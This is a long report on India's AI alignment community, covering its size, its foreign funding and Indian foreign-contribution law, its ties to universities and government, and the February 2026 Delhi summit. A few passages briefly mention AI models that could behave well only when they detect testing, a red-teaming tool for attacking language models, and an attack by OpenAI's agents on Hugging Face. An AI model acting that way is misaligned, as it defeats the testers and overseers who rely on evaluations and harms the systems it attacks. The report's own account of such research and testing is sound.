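| Curious: would sign up for an AI safety event | 200 to 500 | Event lists, a WhatsApp group of about 180, hypothetical capture-recapture results |
| Regularly active: takes part, organises or does research most months | 50 to 120 | Attendance at events, EA India survey |
| Paid full time for alignment research or field-building, living in India | 5 to 25 | Individuals with public profiles, allowance for people without them |

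The curious group is at least 107 people, even if everyone on the mixer's list was also on the online one. It is probably larger than the WhatsApp group, because some people who registered for the events or finished a hackathon project would not have joined that group. The upper figure of 500 allows for a small overlap between the two February lists. It excludes the much larger number of people who have read an article about AI risk or used a chatbot and worried about it.

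Attendance at the February events gives a first estimate of the active group. At most 110 people attended, 70 online and 30 to 40 at the mixer, and with some overlap the total was perhaps 80 or 90. Some of them never came back, while active people elsewhere missed both events. In the EA India survey, only about 30% of respondents had engaged with the national community more than once or twice in the previous three months. Applying that proportion to 200 to 500 curious people gives 60 to 150 active people. Survey respondents tend to be keener than average, so the lower half of that range seems more likely.

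The paid group is the smallest and the hardest to estimate. EA India's alignment coordinator is the one clear case. Sahoo's mix of grants and contract work might qualify, as might the work of a few others whose location or current employment is unclear. The public record therefore supports a count of one to about six people. The range of 5 to 25 assumes that some people work remotely for foreign organisations without advertising it, which is plausible because many of the available jobs are abroad. The number would be far larger if it included staff who work on responsible AI at universities and companies, but most of them work on different problems.

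If these estimates are roughly right, organisers find it much easier to attract interested people than to find them paid work. The estimates would also explain why the same few people appear so often as organisers, speakers and advisers.

### Gender, city and profession

The mixer's organisers noticed a gender imbalance among attendees, although the main summit had seemed reasonably balanced. They published no figures, but the context suggests that women were underrepresented. They had no explanation and asked readers for ideas.

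One likely cause is where the community recruits. In LessWrong's 2024 survey, 92% of respondents worldwide reported being assigned male at birth. Elsey and Moss found about twice as many men as women or people of other genders among respondents to the effective altruism survey. Neither survey gives a breakdown for India. Referrals through friends could preserve the imbalance, since a mostly male group will tend to invite more men. Counting registrations and attendance by gender would help organisers tell whether women are not hearing about events or are deciding not to come.

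Delhi and Bengaluru account for most of the visible activity. Delhi had more hackathon projects. It also hosted the mixer, but the summit was there, so attendance at the mixer doesn't show where people normally live. Organisers reported reading groups in Bengaluru and a recent event in Hyderabad. *Inside EA India* announced in-person effective altruism meetups in Delhi, Bengaluru, Hyderabad, Mumbai and Chennai for April to June 2026. It is unclear how many of these took place or how much they dealt with AI. Students in smaller cities are less likely to appear in any of the counts, because they would have to travel to almost every in-person event.

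There is no breakdown by profession either. The invitation to the Ooty retreat described those already coming as founders, participants in AI Safety Camp, and people from the effective altruism and rationality communities. The hackathon invited software engineers, security researchers and policy specialists, and BlueDot's online event was for professionals, researchers and organisers. Software and machine learning are probably the most common backgrounds. In LessWrong's 2024 survey, 58% of respondents worked in or studied computing of some kind, including 15% in AI.

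People also join the community through law and policy. The main speaker at AI Safety Community Events' *AI Safety Meet-Up India*, an undated one-hour online meeting, was a lawyer who discussed AI governance and job opportunities. Newcomers needed no preparation. Someone who joined through a meeting like that might be a regular member without ever intending to do technical alignment research.

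## Who pays for the work

Foreign donors supply nearly all the documented money for AI alignment work in India. Most of the sums are small, and organisers fill the gaps with unpaid work and their own savings. Funding through Manifund, where anyone can read the requests and see some of the payments, is the best documented, while salaries and private gifts are much harder to trace.

### Foundations and effective altruism funds

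Open Philanthropy, which was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is one of the world's largest funders of AI safety. Open Philanthropy recommended a $62,000 grant to Stiftelsen Impact Academy for the Future Academy, a programme that introduced promising people to effective altruism. Impact Academy later became known in India as the parent of Axiom Futures, but the grant announcement doesn't mention India. It is unclear who paid for Axiom's own course and fellowship.

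An Indian organiser could reasonably apply to two smaller funds within effective altruism. The Long-Term Future Fund makes grants to reduce catastrophic risks, and the EA Infrastructure Fund supports the movement's groups and projects. It is unclear whether either has paid for alignment work in India.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, another foreign grantmaker, has at most an indirect link to the work in India. It agreed to match donations to AI Safety Camp dollar for dollar until 31 March 2026, and up to $50,000 in matching was still available when the camp made its appeal. The camp says some of its remote participants come from India. The matching money kept the programme running, but there is no sign that it paid anyone's living costs in India.

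The Centre for Effective Altruism supports EA India's alignment coordinator through a Community Building Grant and helps fund the EAGxIndia conferences, but the amounts are unclear. Effective Ventures gave the IIT Delhi group 500,000 rupees, or roughly $6,000 at 2023 exchange rates. No later campus group has reported raising as much.

### Grants through Manifund

People seeking funding on Manifund usually post a plan, a minimum budget and a funding goal. Donors pledge money, and the project receives it if the pledges reach the minimum and Manifund approves the grant. Some of the money comes from regrantors, people Manifund trusts to give away a budget as they see fit.

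According to Manifund's *Where regrantors give*, regrantors gave $2.0 million in 146 grants between the second quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. One regrantor, the independent researcher Richard Ngo, gave $15,000 to the Groundless Alignment Residency in October 2025. This is the only grant that clearly went to an organiser in India, and it was less than 1% of the money. Few of the grant titles include a location, so there may have been others.

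Prasad's Manifund account shows that he received the $15,000 and withdrew it about two months later, so it was more than a pledge. The withdrawal doesn't show what he spent the money on.

According to the same account, eight contributions of between $10 and $500 provided $1,000 for Prasad's book project. He signed the grant agreement on 6 April 2024, asked for the money on 24 May and got it in his bank account on 26 June. He received 81,873 rupees and spent 112,364 on 196 copies, so he had to find about 30,000 rupees elsewhere. He also gave $200 through the site to three other projects.

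Another donor, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF), has probably put more money into projects linked to India. It pools money from several donors and aims to act quickly. It has raised more than $30 million and has given $4.6 million to 46 projects on Manifund since 2024, an average of about $100,000 each.

It offered exactly that sum to AI Safety Asia, a non-profit that works with governments across the continent, for activities around the February 2026 summit in Delhi. AI Safety Asia's *AI Crisis Convening at India AI Impact Summit 2026* set out two budgets. The group would run a 55-minute session for ministers, hold follow-up calls with interested governments and write a short private memo for $60,000. The other $40,000 would add a reception for officials. AI Safety Asia still had to sign a grant agreement, and it is unclear when Manifund paid out. The money went towards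 diplomacy in Delhi and should not count as income for India's alignment community.

AISTOF's representative on Manifund, JueYan Zhang, also helped Aashka Patel, an Indian podcaster and educator, attend a conference in Paris. On her Manifund page, *Help a bootstrapped AI risk literacy founder get to Paris*, Patel asked for $3,035.60, including $1,322.49 for flights and $106.75 for a visa. She needed an answer within weeks and expected larger funds to take longer. She later reported spending the money much as planned. Her subject was a simple label to help consumers compare AI products, which is closer to responsible AI than to alignment.

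### The schoolchildren's workshops

Patel also made the largest request from India. She directs EduHelp, an education charity, and wanted to introduce pupils in grades 6 to 8, typically aged 11 to 14, to AI safety before they settled on careers building AI products. She had already run ten workshops for more than 300 pupils in two cities in Gujarat. The next phase would be 50 workshops for 1,500 pupils in ten cities, followed by daily half-hour online discussions and eventually a national competition.

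An early version of the request, Manifund's *AI Championship* page, sought $318,990.36, with a minimum of $275,614.81. It had received no bids. The costs listed under the higher figure add up to $255,192. The remaining $63,798 is exactly a quarter of the listed costs, so it was presumably a reserve for unexpected spending.

Patel later cut the request to $149,824.13, according to Manifund's *Inspiring India’s Middle‑Schoolers to pursue AI Safety, Governance, and X‑Risk Work* page. She removed the coworking space, reduced the reserve to 8% and lowered programme costs by about $69,000. The number of pupils stayed the same, so the cost per pupil fell from about $213 to $100.

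The request received at least partial funding. Patel thanked AISTOF for its support in about May 2026, but the amount isn't public. It is also unclear which version of the budget the grant was based on and whether the 50 workshops have taken place.

Patel estimated that 90% of the 1,500 pupils would sign up for the daily sessions and that 1% of those would go into AI safety. She put the cost at $9,357 for each future researcher discovered. A commenter pointed out that 1% of 1,350 pupils is 13.5, which makes the cost about $11,100 for each person entering the field, and that most of these people would not become leading researchers. Neel Nanda, the Google DeepMind researcher Patel had used as her example of such a discovery, wrote that he wasn't sure he followed the logic. Patel apologised for exaggerating and said the budget figures were approximate.

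The cost estimate depends heavily on the 1% rate. If one pupil in a thousand entered the field instead, each would cost about $111,000. The pilot can't show which rate is more realistic, because it measured interest immediately after a workshop, and schools didn't allow the daily sessions so close to exams. It's possible that no pupils would change career, so Patel was wrong to call her estimate a worst case. She argues that pupils who go on to build AI products would still be more careful about safety, which is plausible but would need a separate test.

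Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley, called teaching safety and ethics early "a great idea". He did not discuss the budget or the expected number of careers.

### What volunteers and participants contribute

AI Safety India tried to raise money for its online course and received nothing, although it asked for a minimum of only $6,710. That amount would have covered software, a little advertising and a reserve, and volunteers were prepared to do the work unpaid. AI Safety India valued their work at $25,000, the amount it would have paid its staff if it had raised $34,210. With $61,710, it would have doubled their pay.

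It proposed modest pay. The programme director would have earned $5,000 for 250 hours, or $20 an hour. The facilitators would have shared $9,000, each working three hours a week for ten weeks. With one facilitator per group, each would have earned $30 an hour if there were ten groups, or $15 if there were twenty.

Patel paid for printing and food at her pilot workshops from her own savings. In early 2026 she had 46,858 rupees (about $511) left, which she expected to last four months. She later reported having 36,858 rupees.

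Participants also pay for some events. Those at the second Ooty retreat contributed roughly $525 in total. Such an event can go ahead without a donor, but that figure doesn't include the organisers' week of work.

Sponsors usually pay for one event at a time. Schmidt Sciences supported the *Global South AI Safety Hackathon* in June 2026, but its contribution to the Indian hubs is unclear. The Bengaluru organisers offered $1,000 to the winning team. In June 2025, Manifund's regrantors had given Apart Research, the hackathon's main organiser, $115,000 to keep it running. Some of that money may have benefited participants in India a year later, but the amount is unknown.

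| Date | Recipient | Purpose | Sum | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undated | Impact Academy | Future Academy, not specific to India | $62,000 | Recommended by the funder |
| Undated, by 2024 | Effective altruism group, IIT Delhi | Campus group | 500,000 rupees | Raised, according to Rai's profile |
| June 2024 | Prasad | Books for students and meetups | $1,000 | Paid |
| 2025 | AI Safety India | Online course | $6,710 to $61,710 | Requested; nothing raised |
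| October 2025 | Groundless Alignment Residency | Residency | $15,000 | Granted and paid out |
| October 2025 to June 2026 | Sahoo | Research and computing | $16,500 | Received, according to Sahoo |
| Early 2026 | Patel | Travel to Paris | $3,035.60 | Paid and spent |
| February 2026 | AI Safety Asia | Ministerial session and reception in Delhi | $100,000 | Offered in full |
| Spring 2026 | Patel, EduHelp | School workshops, early version | $318,990.36 | Requested; no bids on that version |
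| 2026 | Patel, EduHelp | School workshops, reduced version | $149,824.13 | Requested; a grant of unknown size followed |
| Undated | Red Arc Labs | Laboratory and fellowship | Unknown | Awaiting Manifund's approval |

Adding up the table would give a misleading total. The table mixes requests with payments, includes two versions of the same project, and leaves out the coordinator's salary and anything foreign employers pay researchers in India.

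### What Indian law says about foreign money

Most donors are abroad, so organisers have to understand the Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Act of 2010 (FCRA), which Parliament tightened in 2020.

1. **Decide whether the money is a foreign contribution.** The Act covers donations of money, goods or securities from foreign governments, companies, trusts, foundations and citizens. Payment for goods or services in the ordinary course of business doesn't count. Nor, according to the home ministry, do gifts that Indian citizens abroad make from their personal savings through normal banking channels.
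2. **Check whether the Act bars the recipient.** Political parties, election candidates, judges, legislators, journalists and public servants may not accept foreign contributions. Section 4 makes exceptions for these people, including for salaries, scholarships and stipends.
3. **Get registration or prior permission.** Section 11 requires one of these from anyone with "a definite cultural, economic, educational, religious or social programme". To register, an organisation normally has to have existed for three years and spent at least 1.5 million rupees (about $16,000) on its main activities in that time. A newer organisation can seek prior permission, which covers a specific sum from a named donor for a stated purpose. In April 2025 the home ministry gave holders of prior permission three years from approval to receive the money and four to spend it.
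4. **Receive the money in the right account.** The recipient must open a designated account at the State Bank of India's main branch in New Delhi.
5. **Keep and spend it within the limits.** Since 2020, recipients may not pass foreign contributions on to any other person or organisation, even a registered one. They may spend no more than 20% on administration, down from 50% before the amendment.

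The ministry can change the detailed rules by notice, so an organiser should check the current version before accepting a grant.

A student group might want $500 from a foreign charity for printing and food. Its discussions could well count as an educational programme. The group probably has no legal form and has spent far less than 1.5 million rupees, so it could not register. It could set up a society or trust and apply for prior permission, but that is a lot of paperwork for $500. Asking the donor to send books instead of money doesn't necessarily avoid the problem, because the Act covers goods too. The simplest answer may be to ask the college or an Indian donor to pay.

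A registered nonprofit can accept larger grants but can't divide them among student groups. It would have to hire facilitators and book rooms for them itself. This rules out a common way to fund small groups, where a foreign foundation gives one large grant to a national body that knows the local organisers and lets it choose which ones to support.

The limit on administration could also affect how a nonprofit staffs a course. Suppose a registered charity used the budget from AI Safety India's $34,210 request and paid for all of it with foreign money. The director, partnerships lead and marketing lead would cost $15,000, or 44% of the total. If the authorities treated all three as administrative staff, the charity would be well over the limit. Facilitators' pay would probably not count, since the rules exclude trainers' pay at organisations that mainly provide training.

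A lone researcher is usually in a simpler position. Wages from a foreign employer and fees for contract work are payment for services. The Act allows even public servants to accept stipends, and a researcher who lives on a stipend while studying has a good argument that this is not a "programme" under section 11. The position is less clear if the researcher receives a grant to run a course or retreat for others, and it would be sensible to get legal advice before accepting one. Tax is a separate question.

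The public grant records don't include the recipients' legal status or the terms of their agreements, so they can't be used to judge how the Act applied to any of the people or groups named here.

### The lack of Indian donors

Money from within India would avoid these restrictions, but there is no clear record of an Indian foundation, company or government body paying for work described as AI alignment. Public money does go to responsible AI, mostly through universities. The clearest examples of Indian donors to alignment are organisers such as Prasad who have paid part of the cost themselves.

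Companies are one plausible source of funding. The Companies Act of 2013 requires large or profitable ones to spend 2% of their average profits on social purposes, which can include education and some research at public institutions. An alignment course at an IIT might qualify more easily than an independent group with no legal form. Indian citizens with well-paid jobs at AI companies abroad could also give from their savings without it counting as a foreign contribution. The conference survey's answers about funding circles suggest that some people in the wider movement already see the need.

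Relying on foreign donors also gives a few people a lot of influence. Ngo's gift was the only money the residency is known to have raised, and AISTOF or its representative supported both of Patel's projects. If either donor had been unavailable, the projects they supported might have had no money. Donors abroad also have to judge applicants they may never have met, which favours people who already know someone in the field.

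Universities can make independent work much cheaper. Researchers at King's College London asked for £4,000 on Manifund to study how language models could harm poor communities in India. The plan included six months of fieldwork and £20 for each of about 100 participants. The doctoral student on the team already had a university studentship, so the request didn't have to cover living costs. An independent alignment researcher in India would have to raise money for both research and living costs. The King's project is about responsible AI rather than alignment, and there is no record that it raised any money.

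### Whether money or strong projects are scarcer

Small budgets limit what some organisers can do: AI Safety India's volunteers are overloaded, and the residency was only half funded. People with savings can carry on without a grant, so a shortage of money also favours wealthier organisers.

A modest grant at the right time can make a large difference. *Regranting in 2026* describes how Manifund's regrantors gave ChinaTalk, a publication about China and technology, its first outside funding. They granted it $38,000 when it was a part-time operation with a budget of $35,000 a year. But this is one of the successes Manifund chose to publicise, and a fair test would include projects that received similar grants and failed.

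Evidence also suggests that strong proposals are scarce. AI Safety India wanted to spend $6,000 of its $6,710 minimum on software for a free course for about 100 people. The software included both Zoom and Google Meet subscriptions, and a donor might reasonably have questioned the need for two video-call services. Red Arc Labs has yet to show a clear record of research. By contrast, AI Safety Asia, which had confirmed speakers and well-known partners, received an offer for its full budget.

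A failed bid is still poor evidence that the project was weak. AI Safety India's request had no comments, so potential donors may never have read it. The school workshops won support despite a doubtful estimate of their benefits, which suggests that endorsements and persistence matter as well as the quality of the plan. Patel also had a previous grant to report on, while AI Safety India was making its first serious attempt to raise money.

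The lack of published results looks like a bigger obstacle than a general shortage of donors. Foreign funders have shown that they will pay for work in India, but its courses have published no outcomes for them to judge. A donor could fund one small course on condition that the organisers follow up with participants a year later. Volunteers with jobs or exams will probably not make time for the follow-up unless the grant pays for it.

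## Links with Indian universities, the government and the 2026 summit

The alignment community in India has so far had few links with universities or the government. Universities could offer it salaries, students and continuity after an organiser leaves, and the government could act on its advice. The community has used rooms on campus and shared a speaker with an academic centre, but there is no documented case of a member advising the country's AI safety institute or the official safety group for the February 2026 summit.

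A link is stronger when the institution commits more to it. Students can often book a room themselves, but a course needs a professor to teach it for a semester. A seat on an official body requires an invitation, and a claim of influence requires evidence that the advice changed an official decision.

| Kind of link, weakest first | Known cases | Where the evidence stops |
|---|---|---|
| Room on campus | Reading meetups and a hackathon hub at IIT Delhi | Using a room doesn't show that a department supported the work |
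| Shared speaker | A fellow of the Centre for Responsible AI spoke at an online AI safety meetup | One talk, with no known follow-up |
| Taught course | An effective altruism course for credit at IIIT Delhi; academics' own courses on AI safety | No alignment group is known to have helped with the academics' courses |
| Joint research | None known between an Indian alignment group and an Indian university | Individuals may have worked together without publicising it |
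| Seat on an official body | None known for the community; the head of the Centre for Responsible AI has had several | Organisers of closed meetings did not publish every participant's name |
| Influence on a decision | None known | Private advice would leave no public trace |

### What universities teach about alignment

The online course *Responsible & Safe AI Systems* (Kumaraguru, Ravindran and Rajkumar, 2024) probably reached the largest Indian audience for alignment ideas. It offered twelve weeks of free teaching from IIIT Hyderabad and IIT Madras between July and October 2024. No alignment group ran the course, which was hosted on NPTEL, a national platform for online university courses. It had 11,880 people enrolled and 5,114 exam registrations.

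The course covered a fair amount of alignment. The first two weeks included misgeneralisation and "rogue AGI" among the long-term risks. Weeks three and four covered mechanistic interpretability, along with critiques of the idea that making models transparent will make them safe. A later fortnight covered instrumental convergence, power seeking and deception, as well as tools for measuring bias and Indian data-protection law. Two weeks were devoted to privacy and fairness, and another two to uses such as health care and education. The syllabus did not include scalable oversight, which concerns how to supervise highly capable systems.

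The course drew far more people than the estimated 200 to 500 who are curious enough to sign up for an alignment event, because it carried academic credit and appealed to anyone who wanted a certificate in responsible AI. The exam was optional and cost 1,000 rupees, so the people who registered for it were fairly serious, at least about the certificate. Nobody has reported how many of them wanted to go further with alignment, but one in a hundred would be about 50 people, roughly the lower estimate for the whole active community.

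The 2026 version of IIIT Hyderabad's RSAI course has a clearer link with the alignment community. *RSAI Course Materials* now lists artificial general intelligence as one of four modules, alongside an introduction to capabilities and risks, adversarial robustness, and transparency. The course staff also direct students to projects at SPAR and research streams at MATS, two of the programmes that alignment organisers recommend. A student can therefore apply to a research programme after a lecture without meeting an Indian alignment group. These referrals don't show that either programme works with the institute.

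Other colleges can adopt the online course without hiring anyone to teach it. SIT's *Scheme and Syllabus VII to VIII Sem AIML* (2026) lists it as an online elective for students specialising in AI and machine learning, alongside options such as ethical hacking and cryptography. The listing doesn't show whether any student chose it.

Some universities use "alignment" in a narrower sense. IIT Kanpur's *Course Proposal ISXXX Ethics in AI* proposed three of 14 lectures on alignment, covering supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, and two methods of training a model on people's preferences between answers. There is no record of whether the institute taught the course.

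These methods depend on people being able to tell which answer is better. A student can pick the more accurate of two short news summaries, but might judge two 10,000-line programs by their explanations and miss a fault in the code. A course can teach the methods thoroughly without covering the problem of work that people cannot check.

IIT Kharagpur's spring 2026 course went further. It covered why alignment is hard, "superalignment" (the alignment of systems more capable than people), watermarking, and machine unlearning, which removes particular knowledge from a trained model. Students had to complete two programming assignments, which are good preparation for the technical tests used by fellowships.

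### The Centre for Responsible AI

The Centre for Responsible AI (CeRAI) at IIT Madras links much of this teaching to the government. Ravindran, one of the online course's three teachers, heads the centre, and Kumaraguru is an associate faculty fellow there.

The Centre for Responsible AI lists nine entries under "Safe-Ai", but few besides two projects on reinforcement learning are close to alignment. Three of the entries are the course, a summer school and a workshop. None of the titles mentions deception, power seeking or the supervision of systems more capable than people, though titles don't fully describe the research.

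The centre's only documented contact with the alignment community is a talk by one of its fellows, the lawyer who spoke at the online meetup held by AI Safety Community Events. He had a 20-minute slot after a short introduction to BlueDot Impact. The organisers presumably wanted someone who could explain Indian policy.

### The government's safety institute and working group

The IndiaAI Safety Institute is a government body intended to research and test AI safety under the IndiaAI Mission, the national AI programme. Under its "hub and spoke" design, a central office gives work to universities, companies and other partners. A separate body, the Safe and Trusted AI working group, brought together country representatives and international organisations to prepare agreements for the February 2026 summit.

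Accounts differ on how established the institute is. IndiaAI describes it as established. The prime minister called its January 2025 launch the creation of "a dedicated mechanism" for safe deployment, according to EdexLive's *IndiaAI Safety Institute is dedicated mechanism for ethical, safe, and responsible deployment*. But Rudra Chaudhuri wrote in a Hindustan Times opinion article, *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute*, that the ministry had not advertised for a director until May 2026 and that the institute was still not running. Ayush (2026) reported in *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* that on 7 October the mission's chief operating officer was still looking ahead to the institute's "formal constitution". The institute seems to have projects but not yet a working central office.

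The projects mostly deal with harms that are already happening. A second round included two systems for detecting deepfakes and a study of gender bias in language models for agriculture, according to Lokmat Times' *IndiaAI scales up safe AI efforts*. The project closest to alignment is Anvil, a tool that a company and IIIT Dharwad are building to attack language models and see how they fail. Testing with it could show how a malicious user gets dangerous help from a model, but would not necessarily detect a model that behaves well because it can tell it is being tested.

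Alignment groups had one formal opening, in 2025, when the government invited partners to set up "cells" of the institute. Applications were due by 9 June. Universities, start-ups and other legal entities could apply, according to fundsforNGOs, a website that reposts calls for funding. An informal reading group would not have qualified, though a registered company or charity could have. No alignment group is known to have applied, but unsuccessful applications would not normally become public.

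A place in the institute might not have brought much power anyway. According to Mondaq's *India's AI Safety Institute*, participants in a discussion that built on the ministry's consultation wanted the institute to advise and build expertise without regulating. An adviser to such a body could help design a test, but another part of government would have to require companies to take it.

The working group was harder to join because it had no seats for companies or local organisations, but it held an official event at IIT Madras in December 2025. The programme for CeRAI's *Conclave on Safe and Trusted AI* (2025) listed speakers from Anthropic, Microsoft, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, as well as Indian companies, universities and policy organisations, but no Indian alignment group. The organisers had not confirmed the panels, though, and did not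 name the roughly 20 people expected in person at each of two closed discussions, so someone from the community could have attended.

Academics have access to the government that the alignment community lacks. CeRAI's *Advisory Activities* lists membership of two groups under the government's principal scientific adviser, one on AI regulation and the other on deepfakes. Ravindran chaired the summit working group and the committee that drafted India's AI governance guidelines. Because he holds so many roles, he is an efficient contact for anyone who wants officials to hear about alignment, and his own priorities matter a good deal.

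Foreign safety researchers have also had better access to Indian officials. Before the summit, Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative held a closed meeting in New Delhi with two Indian think tanks, Carnegie India and the Observer Research Foundation. The Oxford Martin School's *Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative Hosts Pre-Summit Dialogue in New Delhi* lists India's principal scientific adviser, the head of IndiaAI and Stuart Russell, who has spent years on the problem of controlling advanced AI, among those who attended. Indian officials have therefore had the chance to hear the case for alignment, though probably not from people who organise alignment groups in India.

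Government officials have also heard about alignment from Indian academics. According to Digital Watch's *Building Trustworthy AI Foundations and Practical Pathways*, a senior official from the ministry responsible for village councils appeared on a panel with an Ashoka University scientist and a speaker on alignment. There is no sign that the ministry changed anything afterwards.

New official bodies may give the alignment community more openings. In April 2026 the IT ministry set up an expert committee to advise on technology and policy, and a group to coordinate AI policy between ministries, according to Mint's *AI governance* (2026). No member of the alignment community is known to sit on either. The Global South Research Network for Trustworthy AI, which brought together research institutes and civil society organisations at the summit, may be another opening. An alignment organisation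 with research to contribute would fit better there than in an intergovernmental group.

### What two organisers saw at the summit

Two community organisers attended the summit's governance and policy sessions in February 2026. They were new to policy and presented their account as a first reaction. They liked that anyone could attend for free, even after applying late. They also got a sense of what officials, educators and nonprofits cared about, such as job losses, bias and who owns computing power.

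They thought most of the discussion was vague. Speakers often left questions unanswered, and in the sessions the two attended, nobody discussed gradual disempowerment or the concentration of economic power. Some panellists were much more open about serious risks in private, and the organisers suspected that speakers were managing their tone on stage, perhaps for appearances' sake. They also complained that speakers at a session on education treated AI as a classroom aid and didn't ask which skills would still be worth teaching if AI could do most jobs.

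The Atlantic Council reports that at the first international AI summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in 2023, more than two dozen countries warned of potential "catastrophic" harm from AI. By the Delhi summit, diffusion and development had replaced safety as the organising idea, according to Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026).

The official programme still included safety. *Global South Calls for Collective Action to Shape AI Safety and Standards*, published by Digital India, is the government's account of a session on international coordination, which began from the concern that AI is advancing faster than the institutions meant to govern it. The two organisers could easily have missed this session among hundreds, so their complaint is good evidence about the sessions they attended but weaker evidence about the whole summit.

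The visitors found more of what they wanted at AI Safety Connect, a side event on 18 and 19 February with about 250 attendees, where loss of control was discussed in more detail than they had heard elsewhere. The organiser is a Paris-based group that arranges discussions between governments, companies and researchers. Attendees could approach speakers after their sessions, and one group presented estimates of how much AI misuse would increase cyber risk. Russell and Adam Gleave of FAR AI discussed protocols for controlling AI and inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers what people want from how they behave.

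The visitors also criticised this event. It was aimed at policymakers, so people with technical backgrounds struggled to find suitable contacts. They thought a workshop on "red lines" for AI set its standards far too low, because participants agreed on limits that hardly anyone would oppose and had no clear way to enforce them. When concentration of power came up, nobody offered a practical response. Many people kept saying that safety mattered but could not name an evaluation or report that had shaped their views.

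Nicolas Miailhe, a co-founder of AI Safety Connect, feared that the summit's many themes would dilute what began at Bletchley, according to Transformer's *India’s AI summit is trying to do too much*. In Business Standard's *AI safety frameworks must keep pace with rapid advances in LLM tools*, he suggested that India could become a testing centre for frontier models, much as it had built an industry making generic medicines. This would create jobs for people with alignment skills, although commercial testing might not include tests for deception or loss of control.

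Someone the two organisers knew protested outside the summit for a pause in developing superintelligence. Another person they knew also favoured a pause, out of concern about concentrated power and government surveillance. There is no sign that the protest affected policy. That September the IT ministry saw no reason for India to slow down and said its focus was on applications, according to Business Standard's *No reason for India to slow AI push, focus is on applications* (2026).

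### Ravindran's account of the summit

In the Carnegie India podcast *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?*, Singh and Ravindran (2026) rejected the view that the summit had neglected safety. Ravindran estimated that more than 60% of events and discussions dealt with "access, safety, cross-border collaboration, and related matters". The podcast's written notes leave out "access" and list the topics of that 60% as safety, trust and cross-border collaboration, which makes the claim sound stronger than what he said.

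Ravindran's 60% figure can be correct without contradicting the two organisers. A session on bringing AI to rural clinics could count towards it without addressing whether people will keep control of advanced AI. Sorting the published programme into narrower subjects could settle much of the question. A fair count would separate access, present harms, misuse and loss of control, and would state its rule for sessions that fit more than one category.

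Ravindran also pointed to his working group's guidance note on AI governance, which 22 countries endorsed, and its plan for the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tests and good practice for countries with limited resources. The note identifies issues for national policies to cover and lets each country decide its own policies. He thought almost none of the countries would have supported something more prescriptive. The Commons did not receive enough money to develop its own tests, so it will start by collecting tests that others have developed.

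The disagreement is partly about how likely a catastrophe is. Ravindran said that existential risk was the wrong way to open a conversation in countries where AI could improve basic health care and education. He imagined a speaker beginning with "a 0.0001 percent existential risk". His point was about framing, but the size of the risk also matters. A one-in-a-million risk to eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, and many familiar problems kill far more. A 1% risk amounts to 80 million. Most people who organise around alignment think the risk is well above one in a million, so they see such an opening as a warning rather than a distraction.

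He does take some frontier risks seriously. He worried that AI models could now find and exploit software vulnerabilities by themselves, and he wanted India to use the same models quickly to repair its own systems. The two organisers had left Delhi wanting to help the government prepare for AI cyberattacks. The community and officials could probably work together most easily on this subject, since neither side would first have to change its mind about existential risk.

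They would still spend money differently. Asked whether the next dollar should go to alignment, interpretability or governance, Ravindran chose governance. He also named "existential risk" as one of the two most overused terms in AI safety. These were quick questions that allowed no explanation, so his answers are a rough guide to his views. In the longer discussion, he said there were enough people to study both existential risk and wider social risks.

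### The case for putting present harms first

People who want India to focus on present harms can point to harms that researchers can already measure. Basotia and Kashyap's *Developing AI Safety Benchmarks and Databases in the Indian Context* presents a test of about 21,000 question-and-answer pairs about bias in Indian classrooms. Some questions leave out the information needed to answer them, and a fair model should decline to guess. When a question includes that information, the model should use it and ignore the stereotype.

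For example, a question might describe two pupils from different castes and ask which one cheated, without giving any evidence. A model that names the lower-caste pupil is relying on prejudice. If the next version says the other pupil copied the answers, a model that still names the lower-caste pupil has made a worse mistake. Basotia and Kashyap found that models followed stereotypes about caste and religion especially strongly when the task called for explicit reasoning. Tests designed in the United States or Britain would be unlikely to cover this.

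India may also have more control over these harms. Companies in other countries train the most capable models, but Indian schools, lenders and government offices decide how to use them. An Indian regulator can stop a lender from using a biased system much more easily than it can change how a Californian company trains its next model. Sahiba (2024) argued similarly in *India's AI Safety Institute* that the institute should focus on how particular sectors apply AI and on harms specific to India's social and linguistic groups.

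The alignment community's best reply is that far fewer people work on its problem, so one more researcher could make more difference there if the risk is large enough. Foreign companies can also cause harm in India no matter how careful Indian institutions are. Ayush reports that the mission's chief operating officer cited the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face when he called for proper safeguards. Before 2026, officials had fewer real cases of this kind to cite.

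The summit drew criticism from people concerned with present harms. Amnesty International complained that the summit secured no concrete commitments on practices such as predictive policing, biometric surveillance and automated welfare, according to JURIST's *India AI Impact Summit draws criticism* (2026). BOOM's *India's AI Summit Was a Trade Fair Dressed in Sanskrit* describes a mother who travelled repeatedly to Ranchi and met an impossible new demand each time. The article says the crisis behind her trips "got no panel" at the summit, and blames that crisis on ambitious technology and neglected social realities.

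These critics and the alignment community share at least one concern. A government that can watch everyone and automate decisions about their benefits gains power over them, whether or not the system does what its operator wants. Surveillance was also one of the reasons given for the pause. Alignment groups could work with human-rights organisations on this without first agreeing on how likely a loss of control is.

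### Whether to criticise the government in public

The two organisers thought some members of the community had written about the summit in ways that might not take account of how the Indian government receives criticism. The organisers felt torn between saying what they believed and keeping good relations with officials, and admitted that they had no easy answer.

Members who prefer quiet cooperation can argue that policy depends on relationships. An official who remembers a group mainly for mocking the summit's queues is less likely to invite it to a closed meeting. Organisations that want foreign donations have another reason for caution, because they need the home ministry's permission to receive them. The community is also so small that officials may attribute one member's angry post to all of it.

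The case for public criticism begins with what the organisers saw on stage. If panellists admit serious doubts only in private, voters and journalists never hear them, and officials face little pressure to respond. Alignment groups that do the same will make the problem worse. Quiet cooperation is also hard to evaluate, because a group with no influence can always say that its work is confidential.

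So far the protest has not produced a pause, and no official decision is known to have resulted from private contact with the community. Polite engagement may not be enough to get a hearing either. The scholar Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official, praised the summit's open attendance but noted that the main discussions left out civil society organisations, according to Brookings' *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit*.

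People disagree more about tone than accuracy, and officials can more easily use a specific criticism. If a group says "the summit ignored safety", Ravindran can repeat his reply about the 60%. The group could instead count the sessions on loss of control, publish the number and propose two speakers for the next event. Written responses to government consultations would suit both sides of the community, since officials have asked for them and the writers can publish what they sent.
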